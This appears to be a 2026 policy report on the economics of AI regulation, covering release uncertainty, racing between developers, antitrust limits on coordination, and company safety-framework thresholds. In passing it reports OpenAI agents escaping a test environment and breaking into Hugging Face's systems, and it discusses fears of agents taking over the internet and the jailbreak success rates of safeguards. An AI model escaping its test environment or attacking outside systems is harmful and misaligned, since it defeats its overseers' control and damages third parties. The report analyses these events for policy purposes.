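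Stern estimated that the extra wait cost a pioneer more than 7% of the roughly $94 million needed to bring a high-risk device to market. A separate rough calculation, based on the accounts of one large manufacturer, Medtronic, put the loss at about 8% of a device's lifetime revenue. Medtronic earned 38% of its revenue from products less than three years old. Like the invented example, the calculation assumes that a late product permanently loses its best months of sales.

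Pioneers might wait longer because reviewers don't understand a new technology, or because nobody has settled what evidence an applicant must submit. Stern used data on 183 heart and blood-vessel devices to separate these explanations. The FDA sometimes gives a redesigned device a new product code even though its reviewers know the technology well. For example, it had been approving implantable defibrillators, which correct dangerous heart rhythms, since 1984, but from 1997 it gave some new designs their own codes. The first device in a new code still waited 5.3 to 7.2 months longer, and whether its technology was also new made no measurable difference.

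Stern then measured how approval times changed after the FDA published guidance on how it would judge a type of device. Four guidance documents for stents, heart valves and similar devices covered 64 applications, 49 from before publication and 15 from after. In the most cautious estimate, approval times fell by about 41%, or 6.1 months. It came from comparing each application with two similar ones for devices without guidance. The other estimates were reductions of eight to ten months.

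Fifteen applications is a small sample, and the FDA did not choose the devices at random. It published its guidance for drug-coated stents only after it had approved four of them. By then its reviewers had practice, so some of the improvement might have come without the guidance. The comparison with similar devices only partly accounts for this. The study measured the speed of approval, so it can't show how many devices companies never developed because the rules were unclear.

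Even so, the result is relevant to June 2026. Reviewers without written criteria have to work out what to ask for while an applicant waits, and Stern found that this explained slow approvals better than unfamiliar technology did. Drug applications have long had a standard form, and in Stern's data pioneering drugs were approved slightly faster than those that followed, so slow review of new products is not inevitable. The delays for AI models were much shorter than those for devices, but so is the period in which a model sells best. A pioneering device has the market to itself for 3.8 years on average.

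Clear rules can still be too demanding. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2023) studied cases in which the FDA loosened its requirements for established types of medical device. Companies then produced more and better new technology, with the largest gains among small firms and those with little experience of regulation. A demanding published standard could discourage such firms even if they understood it.

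### Uncertain policy and investment in the wider economy

In *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty*, Baker, Bloom and Davis (2016) tested the link between policy and investment across the American economy. They counted articles in ten newspapers that mentioned the economy, uncertainty and a policy term such as "regulation" or "Congress". Students read 12,000 articles to check that the method worked. The index rose by 135% between 2006 and 2012.

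Other things in the economy also changed in those years, so the economists compared more than 21,000 listed companies with one another. When the index rose, firms that sold more to the federal government, and so depended more on its decisions, cut investment more. For a firm with a quarter of its sales to the government, the index's rise from 2006 to 2012 was associated with a one-time drop of 0.68 percentage points in its quarterly investment rate, about a sixth of the typical rate of 4.2%. Its sales growth did not fall by a statistically significant amount, which fits the theory that uncertainty should reduce irreversible spending before it affects sales.

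Nationally, total investment fell by about 6% after a rise in the index of about the same size. That figure is less reliable because governments change policy when they expect trouble, so a bad outlook could cause both the uncertainty and the fall in investment. Adding consumer confidence to a similar calculation for industrial production shrank the estimated effect by a third to a half.

These numbers don't directly apply to AI developers, which earn most of their money from private customers and worry about losing permission to sell. The closest parallel in the study is that finance and health care companies invested less when newspapers wrote more about uncertain policy in their own field. For finance, where the uncertainty concerned regulation, the effect was statistically clear but small.

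### AI investment after June

There is little sign that AI spending weakened in the second half of 2026, as it should have if unclear release rules strongly discouraged investment. When Anthropic filed the prospectus for its stock market listing in late October, it had raised $141 billion, still held $131 billion of it, and had committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, according to Mowshowitz. In July, some observers doubted whether AI companies could keep raising money, but SemiAnalysis (2026) linked those doubts to expected share sales by the largest cloud companies and a reported delay of OpenAI's listing until 2027. It expected Anthropic to invest more in new models.

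The closest evidence to a 2026 study of how the controls affected an AI firm comes from FutureSearch, a forecasting company that updated its financial model of Anthropic during the shutdown and again after the government lifted the controls. Its middle estimate of Anthropic's value stayed near $1.1 trillion throughout. Its pessimistic estimate was about $627 billion during the shutdown and recovered towards $720 billion afterwards, and its worst-case date for the listing moved from April 2028 back into 2027. FutureSearch estimated that half to three quarters of the damage to the pessimistic forecasts was reversed. These are one forecaster's judgements, not market prices, but they fit well with the theory that an unexplained block makes bad outcomes worse without changing the likely outcome.

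Investment could stay high for several reasons. Investors who expect very large returns will accept some risk that a release will be blocked, as the developer with the cheaper training run does in the invented example. The controls lasted less than three weeks. Companies also plan data centres years ahead, so some of the $800 billion probably dates from before June. No one can observe how much they would have spent under clear rules. A reduction of a sixth, like that at the firms Baker and colleagues studied, would be hard to notice at a company whose revenue had more than doubled in a quarter.

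Still, no good evidence supports the claim that unclear rules have already held back AI investment as a whole. Ball's longer-term warning is more plausible. He argued that investors in data centres are counting on customers worldwide, and that nobody builds a $100 billion data centre to serve a hundred companies chosen by the US government. Those investors' plans would have stopped making sense if officials had kept GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 on short lists of approved customers for a year, but restrictions of 12 or 19 days were too short to test them.

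The burden may also fall more heavily on small companies. A company with $131 billion in hand can survive the loss of a model, but a start-up with only one may not. Stern found that small private companies without a larger owner made up 7% to 17% of the pioneers in heart devices, depending on the definition, and 14% to 23% of the companies that followed them. The samples were small and the gap was only weakly significant. If something similar happens in AI, unclear rules will reduce the number of new frontier developers long before they reduce total spending.

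### Whether customers and cloud providers changed their plans

In June, the research firm Gartner told customers that a government had for the first time cut off an AI model already in use, and that it would probably happen again, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that month that it was never a good idea to have only one option. Ball told Cognitive Revolution that foreign partners had long feared the Americans would turn the models off when they got angry, and that the administration had now confirmed that fear with about 90 minutes' notice.

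Replacing American AI would be hard. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Axios that Chinese models, especially those that customers can download and run themselves, would make an attractive back-up for some uses, but that no other country came close to the United States in data centres or chip production. The European Union started a programme to reduce its dependence on foreign technology, but it announced this before the controls on Anthropic, so they can't have been the cause.

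By the end of September, more than 11,900 customers had each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the previous twelve months, according to the research firm Sacra. Together with the growth in revenue, this makes a mass departure very unlikely. But the count would still include a bank that signed up a second supplier in July and kept paying Anthropic. That bank would also have more reason to pay for software that lets it switch models quickly, which would make the next block less disruptive for the bank and more damaging to the developer.

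Cloud providers do not appear to have cut back either. Amazon had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic and committed up to $25 billion more, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune also suggested in June that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model, but OpenAI began its limited preview ten days later and released the stronger Astra in September.

### What developers would spend differently

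Clear rules would probably change what developers buy, and when, more than how much they spend in total. Some safeguards take a long time to build. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for Americans as well as foreigners because it could not check nationality in real time. With a year's notice that it might have to restrict a model by nationality, a developer could build those checks and ask the companies that resell its models to do the same. Protecting a model's weights against theft also takes a long time, because it involves buildings, hardware and staff that a company can't add in the week before a launch.

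Other safeguards are quick to build once a developer knows what officials want. Anthropic built a filter against Amazon's technique within weeks. If a published rule had defined which jailbreaks were serious enough for a recall, Anthropic could have decided before the launch whether to build the filter, even though it would block more harmless requests.

In the invented example, suppose that one particular safeguard costs $40 million and lowers the chance of a block from 20% to 5%. A developer that knows which safeguard to buy expects a profit of $160 million. Now suppose that three safeguards, each costing $40 million, look equally likely to satisfy officials. A developer that picks one at random expects to lose $40 million, and one that buys all three expects to earn $80 million, half as much as with a clear rule.

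The uncertain developer in that last result buys three safeguards where the informed one buys one, but only because it believes that extra safeguards will improve its chances. Where developers believe this, vague rules may make the public safer, particularly while officials are unsure which safeguards work. A published standard, by contrast, invites companies to do only what it requires. But in June developers had reason to doubt that extra safeguards would help, since the limit on GPT-5.6 covered even Terra, which was no great advance on models already on sale. A developer that sees no link between its safeguards and the decision may prefer to spend its money on lobbying.

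When a developer gets an answer also depends on what officials examine. Ball wanted independent auditors to assess developers as organisations instead of having the government license each model, according to the newsletter The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to June 27, 2026* (2026). A developer could pass such an audit before it started training, when most of its money was still unspent. But an audit of a company can't show what its next model will be able to do. Officials would still need a way to respond if a model turned out to be unexpectedly dangerous, so a small risk of a late block would remain.

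## How competition affects safety, and what shared rules change

If a developer tests a model for an extra month and its rivals do not, it loses a month of early sales. It can also lose customers because of its safeguards. For example, if Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5 blocks a programmer's harmless request, the programmer can switch to a rival's model in minutes. A rule that applied to every developer would still cost them money, but they would no longer lose customers to less careful competitors.

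Most of the benefit of careful testing goes to people outside the company. The victims of a cyberattack or an engineered disease usually have no contract with the developer whose model made it possible. In 2026, some of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. White reports in *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers* that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, insisted that someone has to answer for such attacks. The damage was small, but it fell on a company that had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests. A developer that weighs only its own gains and losses will spend too little to prevent such harm, even if it has no rivals.

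### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers have similar models, and each can either test thoroughly or skip some tests. The invented numbers below are their profits.

| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 5, B gets 10 |
| **A skips** | A gets 10, B gets 5 | A gets 6, B gets 6 |

If A expects B to test, it earns 10 by skipping and 8 by testing. If A expects B to skip, it earns 6 by skipping and 5 by testing. Skipping earns A more whatever B does, and B can reason the same way. So both skip and earn 6, although each would have earned 8 if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

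Now suppose a regulator fines developers that skip testing. A developer weighs the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If that penalty is above 2, skipping earns less than 8 against a rival that tests and less than 4 against one that skips, so testing is more profitable in both cases. A regulator that detects one violation in four needs a fine above 8, which is more than a developer earns by complying. If it detected half of all violations, a fine above 4 would be enough.

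Weak enforcement can be worse for an honest developer than no rule at all. With an expected penalty of 1.5, a developer that skips testing earns more than it would by testing if its rival tests (8.5 instead of 8), but less if its rival skips (4.5 instead of 5). One developer therefore tests and earns 5, while the other skips and treats the fine as a business expense. Without the rule, both would skip and earn 6.

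In this game, a developer has a selfish reason to want a rule that binds both it and its rival, but that depends on the payoffs. If both developers earned 9 when both skipped testing, they would have no reason to agree to test, and only the public would lose. The expected penalty for skipping would then have to exceed 4 to make testing the better choice whatever the rival did. Agreements between developers can therefore prevent the damage that racing does to the developers themselves, but the public needs someone else to protect it from its share of the damage.

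### The research, and when the argument fails

*Racing to the precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2016) presents a well-known formal model of this problem. Several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI will cause no disaster if the team wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Teams may also dislike losing to one another. The model represents this as enmity, which ranges from 0 for a team that doesn't mind who wins to 1 for a team that thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster.

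If the teams know each other's skill, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, up to the maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, it chooses 0.4. If it were any more careful, the second team would do better by cutting its own safety and overtaking. With enmity of 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2. Less obviously, danger in the model can rise when teams know more about each other's progress. This is a possible argument against transparency requirements, although they mostly concern safety measures, and publishing those does not necessarily reveal how close a rival is.

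In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield treated the problem as one that companies can make easier or harder to solve. Trust between companies helps, and so does any change in payoffs that favors cooperation. In the table, developers would be more likely to test if they earned more than 8 when both test, if a lone tester earned more than 5, if a lone skipper earned less than 10, or if each earned less than 6 when both skip testing.

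Customers could make such a change themselves. If they preferred the more careful developer enough to move 3 units of profit to it, then when only one developer tested, it would earn 8 and its rival 7. Each developer would then earn more by testing, whatever its rival did. Businesses care whether a model leaks their data or deletes their files, but they have much less reason to pay for protection against a biological weapon, since it protects everyone whether they pay or not. Buyers also can't easily tell how well a developer has tested.

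Liability could work like a fine. If courts made a developer pay for all the harm it caused, it would have to count the public's losses as its own. This works well for ordinary accidents but badly for very large ones, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose skipping tests creates a 1% chance of harm worth 1,000 units, an expected loss of 10. A developer with assets of 100 would expect to pay only 1, so skipping the tests would still be worthwhile against a rival that runs them. Victims may also struggle to prove which model an attacker used.

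Finally, real developers compete again at every release. Suppose each developer tests as long as the other does, and stops for good once the other skips testing. A developer that skips gains 2 now and loses 2 in every later round, so it does better to keep testing if each round matters more than half as much as the one before. This works only if developers can see what their rivals do and no single round decides the whole race. AI that speeds up its own development could undermine the second condition, because an early lead might become permanent.

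### What developers have written and done

Several developers have said in their safety frameworks that their safeguards may depend on those of their rivals. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, allows the company to relax its requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a highly capable model "without instituting comparable safeguards". OpenAI must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer".

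Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, had a similar clause in a footnote. Anthropic wrote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival passed a capability threshold without equivalent protection and so posed a serious risk to the world. Its reasoning was that its own model would then add little to the danger. The company promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. METR still listed both documents as the companies' latest in December 2025. In version 2.0 of its framework, from February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

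Anthropic went further in version 3.0, in February 2026, which separated what the company would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry. According to TIME, the company also dropped its pledge to stop training if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told the magazine that one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

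These clauses make sense because blocking requests on one model prevents little harm if anyone can already use an unprotected model to plan the same attack. But if the public relies on them, it is protected only slightly better than the least careful developer with a comparable model would protect it. A common standard would make the clauses unnecessary among the companies it covered.

The companies' behaviour is mixed evidence for the argument. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for some safety tests from months to days, under pressure to release models quickly. Yet Anthropic kept Mythos from the public in April 2026, and OpenAI delayed Astra in August. Both companies had a model with unusually strong hacking abilities at the time, which fits Armstrong's prediction that a leader can take more precautions. The danger may also have just been more obvious.

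In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes each company and country as being "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Kaplan signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development across the whole frontier if that became necessary. Their account is evidence of the pressure because they see the release schedules, but it doesn't measure how much testing the pressure has prevented.

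### Amodei's proposal and the answer from Washington

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive made the same argument in his own name. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a group of misaligned agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet. He used "pacing" to mean taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm it, without halting training.

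His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed to this at once, whatever its rivals did.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

In the game, the first step raises the chance of catching a developer that skips safety work. The second changes what rivals do, and the third deals with developers outside the agreement.

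Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX backed the essay the same day (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). Altman promised to give independent evaluators the same access (Grech, 2026, *Dario Is Right*). Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, counts Google as the fourth company to support a possible pause. Altman's quick promise suggests that some safety measures can spread without a law. However, hosting evaluators is a much smaller burden for a developer than delaying a model, so his promise doesn't show that the companies would also slow down together.

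David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers and was the White House AI czar until March, rejected most of the plan. He replied that Anthropic and OpenAI were the frontier, so they could agree not to build superintelligence if it worried them. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks told the companies to stop asking for an approval process, or for a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He thought product liability and market pressure already disciplined developers, and he questioned METR's independence. He told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

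Sacks was right that nothing stops a developer from testing its own models for longer. But his advice requires each company either to accept the loss from slowing down alone or to make an agreement that might be illegal. Europe is about to partly test his alternative, liability. From 9 December, the European Union will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so victims won't have to prove negligence. That should give developers a stronger reason to prevent ordinary harm, but it can't make a company pay in full for a catastrophe that costs more than the company owns.

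President Trump also rejected a slowdown, taking the view that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). According to Grech, Trump added on 14 September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. A developer can't base plans on such a guardrail, for the reasons that became clear in June.

### Whether shared rules favour the largest firms

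Anthropic had an obvious interest in the outcome. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial pressure makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. He did not think the industry should police itself. Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley argued that a slowdown arranged by the leading companies could preserve their lead.

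Whether a shared rule keeps the leading developers ahead depends on what it limits. If every developer may improve its models only at a set rate, those behind can never catch up. If the rule slows only the most capable models, the others have time to catch up. A safety standard doesn't limit pace, so a newcomer can overtake the leaders if it builds the required safeguards. Much of the argument in September mixed up standards with limits on pace, partly because Amodei's second step contains both.

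A standard can still burden small companies more, because some safeguards cost about the same for any company. A $40 million safeguard would take about a quarter of one per cent of Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter, but 40% of the yearly revenue of a start-up that takes in $100 million. The usual response is to exempt companies that don't train frontier models, since those that do already spend so much on training that the safeguard would add only a few per cent. This protects most start-ups, but not a small company with an unusually efficient way to train a powerful model. Exempting that company too would expose the public to a model just as dangerous as its larger rivals', so subsidising its testing would be better than weakening the rules for it.

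Evaluators raise a similar problem. Olson reports that critics think METR's financial and personal ties to the leading developers give competitors a reason to refuse it access. A small developer has good reason to object if people close to its largest rival inspect its unreleased models. Olson also reports that some people with Washington connections were thinking of founding their own evaluators.

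### Developers outside the rules

White reports that Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House committee that would handle an AI bill, called it "extremely naive and extremely dangerous" to expect China to copy American restraint. A third developer that ignored the rule would indeed change the payoffs. If it could take customers from both A and B, A and B might each earn 5 even when both tested, and they would ask the government to drop the rule.

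How much this matters depends on how close the outsiders are to the frontier. Frontier models still account for most business use, even though Chinese models are much cheaper, so American developers seem able to take some precautions without losing many customers. Foreign companies can also accept the same voluntary commitments, as China's Zhipu did in Seoul. A government can apply its standard to every company that sells in its market, wherever the company trains its models.

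A safety standard is harder to enforce on models with open weights, which anyone can download. A government can forbid cloud companies from hosting a model that fails the standard, but it can't remove the copies that people already have. Olson notes that Chinese start-ups made most of the best open models, and that some American companies use them to save money and depend less on the frontier developers. A ban would anger those companies. The chief executives of Nvidia and Microsoft have also embraced open models.

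Once an open model reaches a dangerous capability without effective safeguards, restricting other models with the same capability achieves little. A common standard that excludes open developers therefore delays access to dangerous capabilities for about as long as the best open model lags behind the best covered one. Defenders can use that time to fix software flaws, but the delay is much less useful against biological weapons, because societies can't quickly reduce their vulnerability to a new disease.

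### Agreements between rivals and antitrust law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without asking whether they had good effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. If developers agree on a common test but each still decides when to release its models, they have a fairly good defence. An agreement to release new models more slowly looks much more like a cartel limiting output.

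A safety motive may not protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering society defended its ban on price competition among members by arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. The argument for a joint slowdown is uncomfortably close to the one the Court rejected.

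Within a week of Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in *Buist v. Anthropic*. Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026) explains that they built the case almost entirely on public statements. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow waiver. Altman then said that OpenAI would not wait for one, and its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat the essay as an offer, the responses as acceptance, and the talk of a waiver as proof that the companies knew the risk. They want triple damages and an injunction. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports their argument that a slowdown harms people who pay for AI subscriptions, though they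 do not claim that the safety concerns are fake.

The consumers' suit may fail because public support for an idea is weak evidence of a binding agreement. It could still discourage developers from discussing even ordinary test methods. An antitrust exemption could have reduced this risk. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, but Congress had not enacted one when the consumers sued.

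Officials were hostile to the idea. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The administration later called the request "moat-digging", a way to keep out competitors, according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. That article describes the exemption the companies sought as broad, but Amodei had asked for a narrow one. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse.

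Companies may not need an antitrust exemption to agree on safety standards. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests. The antitrust experts whose answers appear in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly agreed, and nearly all opposed a special exemption from Congress. One recalled that industries have often used safety as a cover for standards that hurt competitors. Most of the experts did want guidance, which a developer can already seek by asking the Justice Department for a business review letter saying whether it intends to challenge a planned agreement. Such a letter would not stop private plaintiffs like those in *Buist*, but developers would know the department's position before committing to the agreement.

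The government could also publish general guidance. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission are rewriting their 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In the new version, the agencies could state that developers may share test methods and reports of dangerous behaviour, while leaving prices and release dates to each company.

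If Congress set the standard, developers would be obeying a law and would not need an agreement with one another. One of the Chamber's experts preferred legislation for a different reason, arguing that the major developers had already shown they lacked the incentive to keep the public safe on their own.

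## Setting capability thresholds and the safeguards they require

A usable safety standard has to name the harm, choose a capability that testers can measure, set a threshold, specify the safeguards required at that threshold, and define what happens when test results are unclear. A law that only told developers to keep the public safe would leave them guessing what they could release. The largest developers have already made most of these choices in their own safety frameworks. The frameworks are similar in outline but differ in details, some of which could decide whether a model is released.

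### From a harm to a test

Developers don't agree on how severe a harm must be for their safety frameworks to cover it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and Europe, covers any incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. A cyberattack that killed 60 hospital patients would therefore count under the *Frontier Governance Framework* but not under the *Preparedness Framework*. A common standard needs a single harm threshold, because testers can't judge whether a model gives dangerous help until they know how much harm counts as dangerous.

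A common standard also needs to list the kinds of harm it covers. METR found that the twelve companies in its survey most often covered biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research. Only some covered persuasion, deception by the model, or models that copy themselves to other computers. OpenAI tracks a capability only if testers can measure it and it could plausibly lead to a severe harm that people couldn't cause with the tools of about 2021. The harm must also be immediate or irreparable. OpenAI decided that persuasion did not meet these criteria and dropped it in April 2025. Google still has a manipulation threshold, which it calls exploratory.

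Testers cannot directly test whether a model could start an epidemic, so they measure related abilities. OpenAI divides the process of developing and using a biological weapon into five stages, from the first idea to the release of the agent, and tests whether the model can supply critical information at each stage. For its automated tests, it decides in advance which score would suggest that the model has reached a threshold.

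Testers often learn more from a low score on such tests than from a high one. A model that can't answer textbook questions about growing a virus won't be able to guide a novice through the laboratory work, but a model that answers them all may still fail to identify the novice's mistakes. OpenAI acknowledges that some of its tests can help rule out a dangerous capability but can't establish one, so it also uses slower and more expensive evidence, such as expert assessments and studies by outside evaluators.

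Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds "alert thresholds", test results that trigger a closer review before a model reaches a dangerous level. Google can lower these thresholds if its models are improving so fast that one might reach the dangerous level between two rounds of tests. A common standard could also include alert thresholds to give developers time to build safeguards.

### Where the companies' thresholds differ

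The table compares the latest available frameworks of three companies: OpenAI's from April 2025, Google's from April 2026, and the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Biological weapons** | *Lower:* significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use a weapon with catastrophic potential. *Upper:* can replace the scarce specialists needed for a new weapon | *High:* gives people with basic technical training meaningful help to create a known threat. *Critical:* enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the work without people | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
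| **Cyberattack** | No threshold in its table | *High:* automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws automatically. *Critical:* does this against many well-protected critical systems, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| **AI research** | Can replace all the company's researchers and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation | *High:* is worth as much as a capable mid-career engineer assisting every researcher. *Critical:* is a superhuman research scientist, or delivers a new generation of models in a fifth of the 2024 time for several months | *Acceleration:* has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. *Automation:* can do the work of any of Google's AI research teams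 at similar cost |

The companies come closest to agreement on the lower threshold for biological weapons. Anthropic and OpenAI describe a person with basic technical training, while Google defines the person by their resources. An expert biologist with little money would therefore fall within Google's definition but outside the other two. OpenAI also measures how much the model adds to the tools of 2021, while Google compares it with a world without generative AI.

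Whether a model requires safeguards can depend on the baseline it is compared with. Suppose 5 out of 100 novices complete a risky laboratory task with 2021 tools, 20 with publicly available AI models, and 22 with a new model. The new model adds 17 successes over the 2021 baseline but only 2 over publicly available models. A standard that used the 2021 baseline would require safeguards for the new model, while one that used today's models might not. The 2021 baseline is easier to plan around because it is fixed. A moving baseline would rise with each weakly protected release, which would make the next model look harmless by comparison.

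The companies differ most on cyberattacks. OpenAI's framework requires it to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, while Google's requires safeguards against cyber misuse only before an external release. If a Google model had produced the results that led OpenAI to restrict Astra in August, Google's cyber threshold would have allowed staff to keep using and developing it, as long as the weights were secure. A separate threshold for models that can evade human oversight might still have led Google to add protections.

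Anthropic's current table has no threshold for cyberattacks, although METR listed cyber operations among the risks covered by the May 2025 version. Even without one, the company kept Mythos from the public in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. But customers and competitors could not have worked out from the table how skilled at hacking a model had to be before Anthropic would hold it back.

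The companies' thresholds for AI research differ in degree. Suppose a generation of models that took 20 weeks to develop in 2024 now takes 10, mostly because AI does much of the work. If 2024 is a fair guide to the pace without AI's help, Anthropic would have crossed its threshold. OpenAI's speed test for its Critical threshold would require the time to fall to 4 weeks and stay there for several months. Google's threshold uses the word "substantially" without putting a number on it.

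Anthropic's threshold is easier to reach, but crossing it has milder consequences. OpenAI must halt development at its Critical threshold unless it has specified safeguards. At its threshold, Anthropic plans to pursue ambitious security research, log and analyse all critical development work, and publish risk reports that an outside expert reviews. So a standard that copied only the lower threshold would not necessarily be stricter.

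### Attaching safeguards to a threshold

Standard-setters can list the required safeguards or describe the result they must achieve. Anthropic has tried both. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy set "AI Safety Levels", each with its own required protections, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the February 2026 version dropped the pledge to pause and replaced these fixed requirements with more flexible responses.

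Anthropic still lists specific measures for its lower weapons threshold, including filters on requests and answers, exemptions for trusted users, and rewards for outsiders who find jailbreaks. For the industry as a whole, it mostly recommends that a developer "make a strong argument" that neither its users nor anyone who steals its model weights will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, because, it says, nobody can yet specify in detail which tests and safeguards future models will need. Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a strong argument, and thinks that third parties should ideally decide which arguments are adequate. Until such a third party exists and has published some decisions, developers will have little guidance on what this standard allows them to release.

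OpenAI's requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk has the same weakness. A 2025 commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that the company had not stated how sure it must be that its safeguards work, and concluded that the framework was not much of a commitment.

A standard could specify how many attempts a safeguard must withstand. At Astra's refusal rate of 91.5%, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have a 59% chance of getting past the refusals at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other safeguards, so this is not an estimate of Astra's actual risk, but it shows that a refusal rate alone is a poor measure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also includes a test that the model passes only if it withstands every one of a given number of attacks. A regulator could set that number and the skill of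 the attackers, and tell developers both in advance.

Google and Anthropic both refer to the think tank RAND's scale of security levels, which runs from 1 to 5, for protecting a model's weights. Google recommends slightly more than level 2 for its weapons and cyber thresholds, level 3 for accelerated AI research and level 4 for full automation. Anthropic recommends roughly level 4 for its upper weapons threshold and for automated research, but only if the whole industry adopts it. Google adopts the goals of each level without committing to RAND's specific measures, so two companies at "level 3" may have quite different protections.

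The Astra case shows the problem with leaving safeguards until later. In April 2025, OpenAI had not specified what protections a Critical model would need, and expected to update its framework before it had such a model. It still had not updated the framework when it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days later, OpenAI promised a revision and described what it had done in the meantime. After the attack on Hugging Face, it had paused some training for two weeks. It then continued on a smaller scale and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

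It is debatable whether this satisfied the rule to "halt further development", because OpenAI announced stricter controls on the day it reported the possible breach of the threshold. Either way, OpenAI had to design its protections for a Critical model when it probably already had one. Its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers. A developer that had known this a year earlier could have planned for the extra capacity.

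### When a result falls near the threshold

Test scores contain random error, so a standard needs a rule for close results. Suppose a threshold is 50 points and a model scores 46, with a standard error of 4. The standard error measures how much the score would typically vary if testers repeated the test with similar tasks.

If the rule looks only at the score, the developer may release the model, because 46 is below 50. If the rule instead requires 95% confidence that the model is below the threshold, the score has to be lower than the threshold by at least 1.645 standard errors:

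50 − 1.645 × 4 = 43.4

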